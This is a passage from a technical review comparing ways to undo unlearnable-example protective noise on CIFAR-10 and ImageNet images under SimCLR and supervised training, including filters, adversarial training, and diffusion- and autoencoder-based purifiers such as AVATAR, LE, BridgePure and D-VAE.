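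Grayscale lowers accuracy on clean images by only about two points, but its benefit depends heavily on the attack. In supervised tests by Liu, Backes and Zhang, it raised accuracy on UE images from 18.5% to 91.1% but left accuracy on T-AP images at 10.0%. *Semantic Deep Hiding* reports only 69.3% for UE, so the UE result also seems to depend on how the publisher generated the noise.

Results for UEraser also vary. Qin and colleagues reached 95.2% on UE images, while Liu, Backes and Zhang reached 72.0% with UEraser-Max. Their models reached only 79.9% on clean images, which suggests they hadn't finished training. Liu, Backes and Zhang trained supervised models for 100 epochs, while UEraser's developers used 300 for UEraser-Max in a later benchmark.

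### Removing contrastive poisoning

CP lowers the contrastive loss directly, so it is a harder test for these countermeasures. He et al. applied them to SimCLR on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and a clean probe. SimCLR reached 91.8% accuracy on clean images without a countermeasure.

| Countermeasure | CP, sample-wise (%) | CP, class-wise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 68.9 |
| Cutout, 16 by 16 pixels | 47.7 | 75.0 |
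| Random noise, standard deviation 8/255 | 54.1 | 90.3 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 64/255 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| Blur, 3 by 3 kernel | 47.8 | 87.9 |
| Blur, 15 by 15 kernel | 59.7 | 62.0 |
| AdvCL | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| Matrix completion | 85.6 | 88.2 |

A small blur almost undoes class-wise noise but barely affects sample-wise noise. This is probably largely because the class-wise patterns look like chessboards, and blur averages out fine alternating patterns. Class-wise noise also gives the publisher less freedom, because one pattern of 3,072 values has to work for 5,000 different images, while sample-wise noise lets the publisher choose 3,072 values for each image.

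Weak random noise restores accuracy almost to the clean level, which is harder to explain because a fixed pattern repeated across thousands of images should still be detectable under noise of similar size. The pattern may depend on precise differences between neighbouring pixels that random noise makes unreliable.

Stronger filters don't always help. The large blur kernel, which spans almost half the width of a CIFAR-10 image, makes accuracy on class-wise CP lower than it is with no countermeasure, presumably because it blurs the objects too. Strong random noise gives exactly the same accuracy for both kinds of CP, which suggests that damage to the images is now the main thing limiting accuracy.

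Matrix completion gives the best average result. He and colleagues randomly drop a quarter of the pixels and rebuild them from a low-rank fit, which describes each row of an image as a mixture of a limited number of shared patterns. They remove half of the fit's components, or 16 of the 32 possible for a CIFAR-10 colour channel. Neighbouring rows of a photograph resemble each other, so a few patterns capture most of the picture, but they capture irregular noise poorly. Dropping different pixels each time also prevents the encoder from relying on an exact noise pattern.

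Accuracy after matrix completion is 3.6 to 6.2 points below the clean result. He et al. don't report how matrix completion affects clean images, so the gap could come from the method degrading the images, from leftover noise, or from both. They tested it only on CP, but it would be worth trying on AUE, where blur works poorly and AdvCL has a substantial drawback.

### JPEG with SimCLR

JPEG compression is among the best filters for supervised training, but there is little evidence on how well it works with SimCLR. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested this combination in *APBench*, a benchmark of attacks and countermeasures, but only on CP and TUE. They compressed the images at quality 10 before SimCLR's augmentations and used a ResNet-18. They don't state whether the probe was trained on clean or protected images, and the results table doesn't name its dataset, although the accuracies are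 typical of CIFAR-10.

| Training | Attack | No filter (%) | Grayscale (%) | JPEG (%) | UEraser-Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | CP | 47.3 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.4 |
| | TUE | 57.1 | 56.4 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| MoCo | CP | 53.8 | 53.3 | 65.4 | 72.1 |
| | TUE | 66.7 | 65.0 | 67.3 | 74.8 |

Grayscale slightly lowers accuracy in all four cases, as expected if the contrastive augmentations already remove most colour-only noise. JPEG compression raises SimCLR's accuracy by 10 to 20 points but leaves it well below the 82 to 85% that supervised models usually reach with it.

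This result is hard to interpret without a clean baseline. Heavy compression may hurt SimCLR more than supervised training, because random crops enlarge the compression artefacts along with the picture, or much of the contrastive noise may survive compression. The earlier table covers only supervised training, so it can't settle how well JPEG would work with SimCLR on UE, AP, AUE or AAP images, and nobody seems to have published results for that combination.

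Newer attacks also resist JPEG in supervised training. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) tested JPEG qualities from 90 to 10 and found that its attack, which generates noise using only linear classifiers, was among the most robust. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) spreads the noise across coarse and fine patterns, so removing the fine ones leaves the coarse ones in place. Supervised models trained on the protected images stayed near chance accuracy across a wide range of JPEG qualities.

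### Larger photographs

On ImageNet-100, adversarial training often makes SimCLR worse. Styborski and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to compare it with ISS and their own method, VESPR. The AP, CP and UE rows use a fifth of the training images. Accuracies are in percent.

| Attack | SimCLR | SimCLR with adversarial training | Supervised with ISS | VESPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 60.9 | 71.6 | 74.8 |
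| AP | 41.8 | 40.5 | 24.2 | 48.7 |
| CP | 14.8 | 44.0 | 50.2 | 54.4 |
| CUDA | 26.1 | 31.8 | 3.6 | 45.2 |
| LSP, at 16/255 | 62.1 | 49.0 | 33.7 | 56.3 |
| OPS | 62.2 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 63.3 |
| REM | 65.3 | 54.3 | 67.5 | 70.4 |
| UE | 50.0 | 40.9 | 41.2 | 49.3 |

Adversarial training lowers SimCLR's accuracy by ten points on clean images and also lowers it on five of the seven attacks. It helps a lot only against CP. Styborski and colleagues limited the training noise to 4/255, so it couldn't fully cancel protective noise of 8/255. A larger limit might remove more of the protection but reduce accuracy on clean images further.

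JPEG and the other ISS filters are also much less effective on ImageNet photographs. Supervised training with ISS reached 72 to 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for every attack except CUDA, but on ImageNet-100 it exceeded 60% only on REM. SimCLR without any filter was more accurate than supervised training with ISS on five of the seven attacks on both datasets. In *APBench*, supervised models trained on 20,000 compressed ImageNet photographs reached only 32 to 41% on UE, REM and LSP, compared with 72.4% on clean photographs without compression.

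VESPR trains one encoder with both a contrastive loss and a supervised loss. For one view of each image, it finds a small perturbation that raises the supervised loss, then trains on the perturbed view with both losses. Supervised training tends to rely on the protective noise, so a perturbation that raises the supervised loss should disrupt that noise in particular. Average accuracy across the seven attacks was 55.4% with this perturbation, 53.3% when Styborski and colleagues used the contrastive loss to find it, and 52.3% with random noise.

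The method beats plain SimCLR on five attacks and raises accuracy on CUDA by 19 points, but it does worse on LSP and slightly worse on UE. On CIFAR-10 it raises accuracy from 75.8% to 86.8% for AP and from 66.6% to 80.3% for CUDA. It needs labels throughout training, so a collector who has only unlabelled images for the encoder can't use it.

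## Recovering SimCLR accuracy with generative purification

Filters change every image by the same fixed rule. A collector can instead use a generative model, a network that has learned what images look like, to rebuild each protected image without its noise. The collector does this once and can then train on the rebuilt images with SimCLR or any other method.

On CIFAR-10, the purification method AVATAR restores about four fifths of the accuracy that SimCLR loses to the strongest attacks. But it relies on a generative model trained on the unprotected originals, which a real collector would rarely have. The four main methods differ most in how much unprotected data they need.

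| Method | Unprotected images needed for CIFAR-10 | How it separates the noise from the picture |
|---|---|---|
| D-VAE | None, but it needs labels | Compresses each image so strongly that faint noise doesn't fit, and estimates the noise with the help of the class |
| BridgePure | 500 to 4,000, each with its protected version | Learns from these pairs how to turn a protected image back into the original |
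| LE | About 10,000 | Drowns the protective noise in random noise, then removes both while staying close to the protected image |
| AVATAR | The 50,000 originals | Does the same as LE, but without staying close to the protected image |

### Purification without clean images

D-VAE comes from *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024). A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. If the code can carry only a little information, the rebuilt image keeps the large shapes that make up most of the picture but loses most of the faint protective noise.

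Compression also removes fine texture, so instead of simply keeping the compressed images, D-VAE learns one set of numbers for each class and uses them to reconstruct the noise. It subtracts this estimate from the protected images, then processes the result a second time to get the final images.

The class-specific part makes D-VAE unsuitable for a collector who has labels only for the linear probe. It would probably also help little against sample-wise contrastive poisoning (CP), whose noise doesn't indicate the class.

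### Learning from pairs of images

BridgePure, by Wang, Lu and colleagues, exploits the fact that protection tools are often open to anyone. A collector who finds a few hundred unprotected pictures similar to the protected ones can run them through the same tool. The resulting before-and-after pairs show how the tool changes an image.

The collector then trains a diffusion bridge on the pairs. An ordinary diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image in many small steps, whereas a bridge learns a path from the protected version of an image to the original. To purify a new picture, the bridge starts from the protected version and takes 40 steps, using that version as a guide at every step, so it should change little except the protection.

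Wang, Lu and colleagues found that a bridge trained on pairs from one attack often works badly on another. Pairs from a different dataset are also much less useful. With pairs from CIFAR-100, supervised accuracy on protected CIFAR-10 exceeded 90% for two simple attacks, LSP and OPS, but stayed below 80% for the other seven.

Training the bridge for CIFAR-10 took about 22.5 hours on one Nvidia A100 graphics card. Purifying 64 larger photographs took 138 seconds. At that rate, purifying the 130,000 images of ImageNet-100 would take a little over three days on one card, which is slow but feasible for a determined collector.

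### Diffusion models trained on clean images

LE (short for learnable examples), by Jiang and colleagues, and AVATAR, which Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie introduced in 2023, both start by adding random noise. If $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ the protective noise and $\varepsilon$ standard Gaussian noise, the image after $t$ steps is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon,$$

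where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. A diffusion model trained on clean images then removes the noise step by step. It has learned what clean images look like, so it tends to fill in what it can no longer see with ordinary image content and not with the protective pattern.

Suppose $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$. Diffusion models usually rescale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so the random noise has a typical size of about 40 on the ordinary 0 to 255 scale. Protective noise of 8 shrinks to 7.6 and is hard to detect under the random noise. A difference of 100 between an object and its background shrinks only to 95, so the object stays visible. Fur or grass may vary by no more than the protective noise does, so the model has to fill in an estimate of the original texture.

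More random noise hides the protection better but also destroys more of the picture. Jiang and colleagues found that several rounds with a little noise work better than one round with a lot. They also added a correction to each denoising step:

$$-\sigma_t^2\,\nabla\big(\lambda_1 D_{\text{pixel}}+\lambda_2 D_{\text{perceptual}}\big).$$

$\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the step, and the two $D$ terms measure how far the picture has moved from the protected image, with the same amount of random noise added to both. The first term compares pixels, and the second compares features from a separate network. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how strongly these terms keep the picture close to the protected image. The protected image differs from the original by at most 8/255, so a picture close to it is also close to the original. With supervised training on UE images, this correction raised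 accuracy by 1.2 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

LE needs less clean data than AVATAR because it fine-tunes a diffusion model already trained on another dataset. For CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned on the 10,000 test images without their labels. They then measured accuracy on the same images, which could make LE look better than it is.

The effect is probably small. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100 instead gave 92.1% supervised accuracy on UE-protected CIFAR-10, compared with 93.1% in the main experiment. Even a model trained only on photographs of house numbers gave 89.3%. Matching the diffusion model's training data to the protected dataset mattered more for CIFAR-100, where the house-number model reached only 52.9%, compared with 70.9% in the main experiment.

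### Supervised accuracy after purification

Wang, Lu and colleagues compared all four methods under supervised training, which gives a reference point for the SimCLR results. They protected 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, purified them and trained a ResNet-18 on them. Training on the unprotected images gave 94.0% accuracy. The figures below are percentages.

| Method | UE | REM | LSP | OPS | T-AP |
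|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purification | 23.8 | 21.0 | 13.9 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| D-VAE | 88.8 | 83.1 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 83.2 |
| BridgePure, 500 pairs | 93.6 | 84.3 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 86.8 |
| BridgePure, 4,000 pairs | 93.9 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 92.9 |
| LE | 90.7 | 90.4 | 91.2 | 58.6 | 91.6 |
| AVATAR | 88.5 | 89.7 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 90.8 |

With 4,000 pairs, BridgePure comes within about a point of the clean result on all five attacks. With 500 pairs, it does worse than LE and AVATAR on T-AP and REM, so those attacks seem harder to learn from a few examples. The BridgePure figures slightly overstate its performance because they are the best of four settings for each attack.

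The experiment also gives BridgePure an advantage because Wang, Lu and colleagues generated the noise for the pairs and the protected images together, whereas a real collector would send new pictures to the tool later. They report that BridgePure also works on attacks that don't require generating the noise together.

A few clean images recover far more accuracy when used as pairs than when added to the training data. Adding 4,000 unprotected images to the UE-protected set raised supervised accuracy to only 77.9%, while BridgePure reached 93.6% with 500 pairs.

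LE may do poorly on OPS because its correction keeps the output close to the protected image. OPS changes the colour of a single pixel by far more than 8/255, and the correction may restore that change. AVATAR has no such correction and reaches 87.9% on OPS.

The evidence on whether D-VAE outperforms AVATAR is mixed. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* reports that D-VAE beats AVATAR on every attack on CIFAR-10. In the comparison by Wang, Lu and colleagues, AVATAR did better on five of nine attacks, and its lead on T-AP was more than seven points. Both comparisons used supervised training, so neither shows how well SimCLR would learn from images purified with D-VAE.

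### AVATAR with SimCLR

Wang, Zhu and Gao tested AVATAR with both supervised training and SimCLR on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18. To compare the two, it helps to calculate what share of the lost accuracy the collector regains:

$$\text{share regained}=\frac{\text{accuracy after purification}-\text{accuracy on protected images}}{\text{accuracy on clean images}-\text{accuracy on protected images}}.$$

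For T-AP under SimCLR, accuracy was 48.4% on protected images, 81.1% after purification and 91.3% on clean images. Purification therefore recovered 32.7 of the 42.9 percentage points lost to the protection, a share of 76%.

| Attack | SimCLR after AVATAR (%) | Share regained | Points below clean | Supervised after AVATAR (%) | Share regained | Points below clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-AP | 81.1 | 76% | 10.2 | 87.7 | 91% | 7.8 |
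| T-AAP | 80.8 | 80% | 10.5 | 88.0 | 91% | 7.5 |
| UT-AAP | 79.9 | 81% | 11.4 | 86.6 | 86% | 8.9 |
| AUE | 83.1 | 79% | 8.2 | 85.0 | 86% | 10.5 |
| TUE | 83.0 | 81% | 8.3 | 83.2 | 86% | 12.3 |

Supervised training regains a larger share of its lost accuracy than SimCLR does on all five attacks, partly because it had lost more. With AUE, for example, its accuracy before purification is 18.9%, while SimCLR's is 52.4%. With both AUE and TUE, SimCLR loses less to begin with and ends up closer to its own clean accuracy than supervised training does. With the three versions of adversarial poisoning, SimCLR ends up further from its clean accuracy.

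AVATAR is the best countermeasure in that paper's SimCLR tests, but it beats the better of blur and AdvCL by only 1 to 3 points. Neither of those needs a diffusion model. Supervised training on JPEG-compressed images does better than SimCLR with AVATAR on every attack in the table except TUE.

AVATAR's need for clean data also limits how far these results apply to a real publisher. The test is realistic only if someone else trained a diffusion model on the original images and released the model but not the images. A collector using a diffusion model trained on other images would probably get somewhat lower accuracy.

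As with AdvCL, SimCLR's accuracy after AVATAR is similar for all five attacks, which suggests that much of the remaining loss comes from AVATAR itself rather than leftover noise. Measuring how AVATAR affects clean images would test this, but Wang, Zhu and Gao don't report it.

### LE and BridgePure on contrastive noise

Jiang and colleagues tested LE on CP and UC-CLIP, two attacks that also work against SimCLR. UC-CLIP is a version of unlearnable clusters that groups images with CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions. For UC-CLIP they used Pets, a dataset of 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and noise of up to 16/255.

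| Attack and dataset | Method | Clean (%) | Protected (%) | After LE (%) | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP, CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 90.4 | 44.9 | 86.6 | 92% |
| | MoCo | 89.3 | 55.1 | 86.0 | 90% |
| | BYOL | 92.2 | 59.6 | 85.7 | 80% |
| CP, CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 63.6 | 34.7 | 57.4 | 79% |
| | MoCo | 65.2 | 41.9 | 57.1 | 65% |
| | BYOL | 65.3 | 39.2 | 57.2 | 69% |
| UC-CLIP, Pets | SimCLR | 48.3 | 26.1 | 47.5 | 96% |

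Many of the figures for protected images are identical to those of He and colleagues, so Jiang and colleagues probably took them from that paper. If so, the clean accuracy of 90.4% for SimCLR may be a mistake, because He and colleagues report 90.4% for images with random noise and 91.8% for clean images. With 91.8% as the reference, LE recovers 89% of the lost accuracy instead of 92%, so the conclusion hardly changes.

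The two CP datasets also seem to use different kinds of noise. SimCLR's 44.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 matches sample-wise CP in the original paper, while its 34.7% on CIFAR-100 matches class-wise CP. LE's result on CIFAR-100 therefore doesn't show how well LE would handle the stronger sample-wise version.

LE's lead over simpler countermeasures is smaller than it appears. For SimCLR on CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues compare LE only with AdvCL, random noise and cutout, using figures that match those of He and colleagues. The comparison omits matrix completion, which needs no clean images and reached 85.6% in He and colleagues' paper, only a point below LE.

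The UC-CLIP result is more impressive because LE removes almost all of the protection, even though the noise was twice as strong as usual. But LE's diffusion model trains on the unlabelled test set by default, and Pets has about as many test images as training images. A collector with that many clean pictures of the same breeds would already have a strong advantage.

BridgePure is the only other method of the four in the table that was tested with SimCLR. Wang, Lu and colleagues purified images protected with CP, TUE and AUE, trained a ResNet-18 encoder on them and fitted a linear probe. They show the results only in a chart and conclude that a limited number of pairs significantly restores accuracy. The supervised results suggest that BridgePure would leave less damage than AVATAR on AUE and TUE, but a direct comparison would require running both methods on the same protected images.

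### Purifying UE images could backfire

None of these SimCLR tests includes UE, and there seem to be no published results for SimCLR on purified UE images. The omission is understandable because UE barely affects SimCLR, but such results would still be useful, since a collector who can't identify the attack might purify everything to be safe.

Even perfect purification could raise SimCLR's accuracy by only 2.3 points in this case, so purification helps only if its side effects lower accuracy by less than that. The available evidence suggests that diffusion purification often lowers accuracy by more.

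The most direct evidence comes from *DiffUE* (Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026), which ran LE on clean CIFAR-10 images before supervised training. This lowered accuracy from 95.6% to 91.2%. Training on UE images after LE gave 90.3%, less than a point lower, so most of the remaining loss came from the purification rather than leftover noise.

LE lowered accuracy less in the original experiments by Jiang and colleagues. Supervised accuracy on purified UE images was 93.1%, 2.2 points below clean training, so LE can't have lowered it by much more than that. The two groups may have used different settings or diffusion models.

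Wang, Lu and colleagues also compared purified CIFAR-10 images with the originals, using two standard measures of image similarity. Images purified with D-VAE, AVATAR or LE were less similar to the originals than the protected images were. These methods remove the protective noise but introduce larger changes of their own. Only BridgePure made the images more similar to the originals.

We can therefore only infer that AVATAR or LE would not raise SimCLR's accuracy on UE images. If AVATAR lowers SimCLR's accuracy on UE images as much as the AUE and TUE results suggest, accuracy would fall from 89% to about 83%. The drop could be smaller if leftover noise caused some of the shortfall on AUE and TUE images. BridgePure would probably not lower accuracy, since supervised accuracy on UE images after BridgePure came within half a point of clean training, but it would take a day of computing and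 could raise SimCLR's accuracy by at most about two points.

The same reasoning applies to the other nine attacks that barely affect SimCLR. A collector who plans to use SimCLR and suspects one of these attacks would probably do best to leave the images unchanged.

### Attacks designed to resist purification

Purification works because protective noise is small and looks unlike anything in a photograph. Meerza and colleagues' proposed attack, DiffUE, avoids this weakness by slightly changing the content of the picture.

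This protection uses a diffusion autoencoder, which splits an image into two codes. The first is 512 numbers that describe the overall content, and the second records the remaining detail. The publisher changes only the first code, then turns both back into an image. As with UE, the publisher alternates between choosing a change that lowers a classifier's loss and training the classifier. The result can look like a gentle shift in lighting or tone, which a diffusion model trained on natural images is unlikely to remove.

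The table gives supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. SEM (stable error-minimising) is a version of UE that withstands random changes to the noise.

| Countermeasure | Clean images | UE | REM | SEM | DiffUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 12.0 | 13.2 | 18.9 | 10.8 |
| Grayscale | 91.7 | 83.2 | 63.9 | 34.2 | 14.0 |
| UEraser | 92.8 | 90.2 | 87.4 | 81.6 | 14.2 |
| LE | 91.2 | 90.3 | 89.6 | 89.3 | 34.0 |

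LE is the most effective of the three countermeasures against DiffUE, but accuracy is still 57 points lower than with clean images. For the older attacks, LE recovers almost all of the lost accuracy.

It is less certain how visible the changes are. Meerza and colleagues chose the strength to keep each pixel's change within 4/255, based on tests that altered 50 of the 512 numbers. But the image quality they report on ImageNet (a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 32.9) implies a typical change of nearly 6/255. Some of this may come from the autoencoder, which doesn't reproduce images perfectly. The figures for UE and REM also imply larger changes than their stated limit of 8/255 allows, so the measurements may be faulty. The 56 photographers, artists and content creators surveyed rated DiffUE images almost as natural as the originals.

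LE is the only generative purifier in these tests. BridgePure might do better because it learns from examples how a particular tool changes images, and doesn't assume that the change is small or unnatural. It already works against OPS, where LE fails. If a publisher offered DiffUE as a public tool, a collector could use it to produce the pairs of original and protected images that BridgePure learns from. Wang, Lu and colleagues therefore recommend that protection services check who owns an image before processing it.

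Meerza and colleagues didn't test DiffUE against any contrastive method, and it may not protect against SimCLR at all. It lowers the same supervised loss as UE, and the only augmentations they mention are random crops and flips, which are much milder than SimCLR's. SimCLR's colour jitter could also hide a shift in lighting or tone. On the other hand, DiffUE changes the whole picture and survives conversion to greyscale, like the blur in CUDA, which does harm SimCLR. A publisher would need to train SimCLR on unpurified DiffUE images before relying on DiffUE, because resistance to purification is of little use if the collector can get good accuracy without purifying the images.
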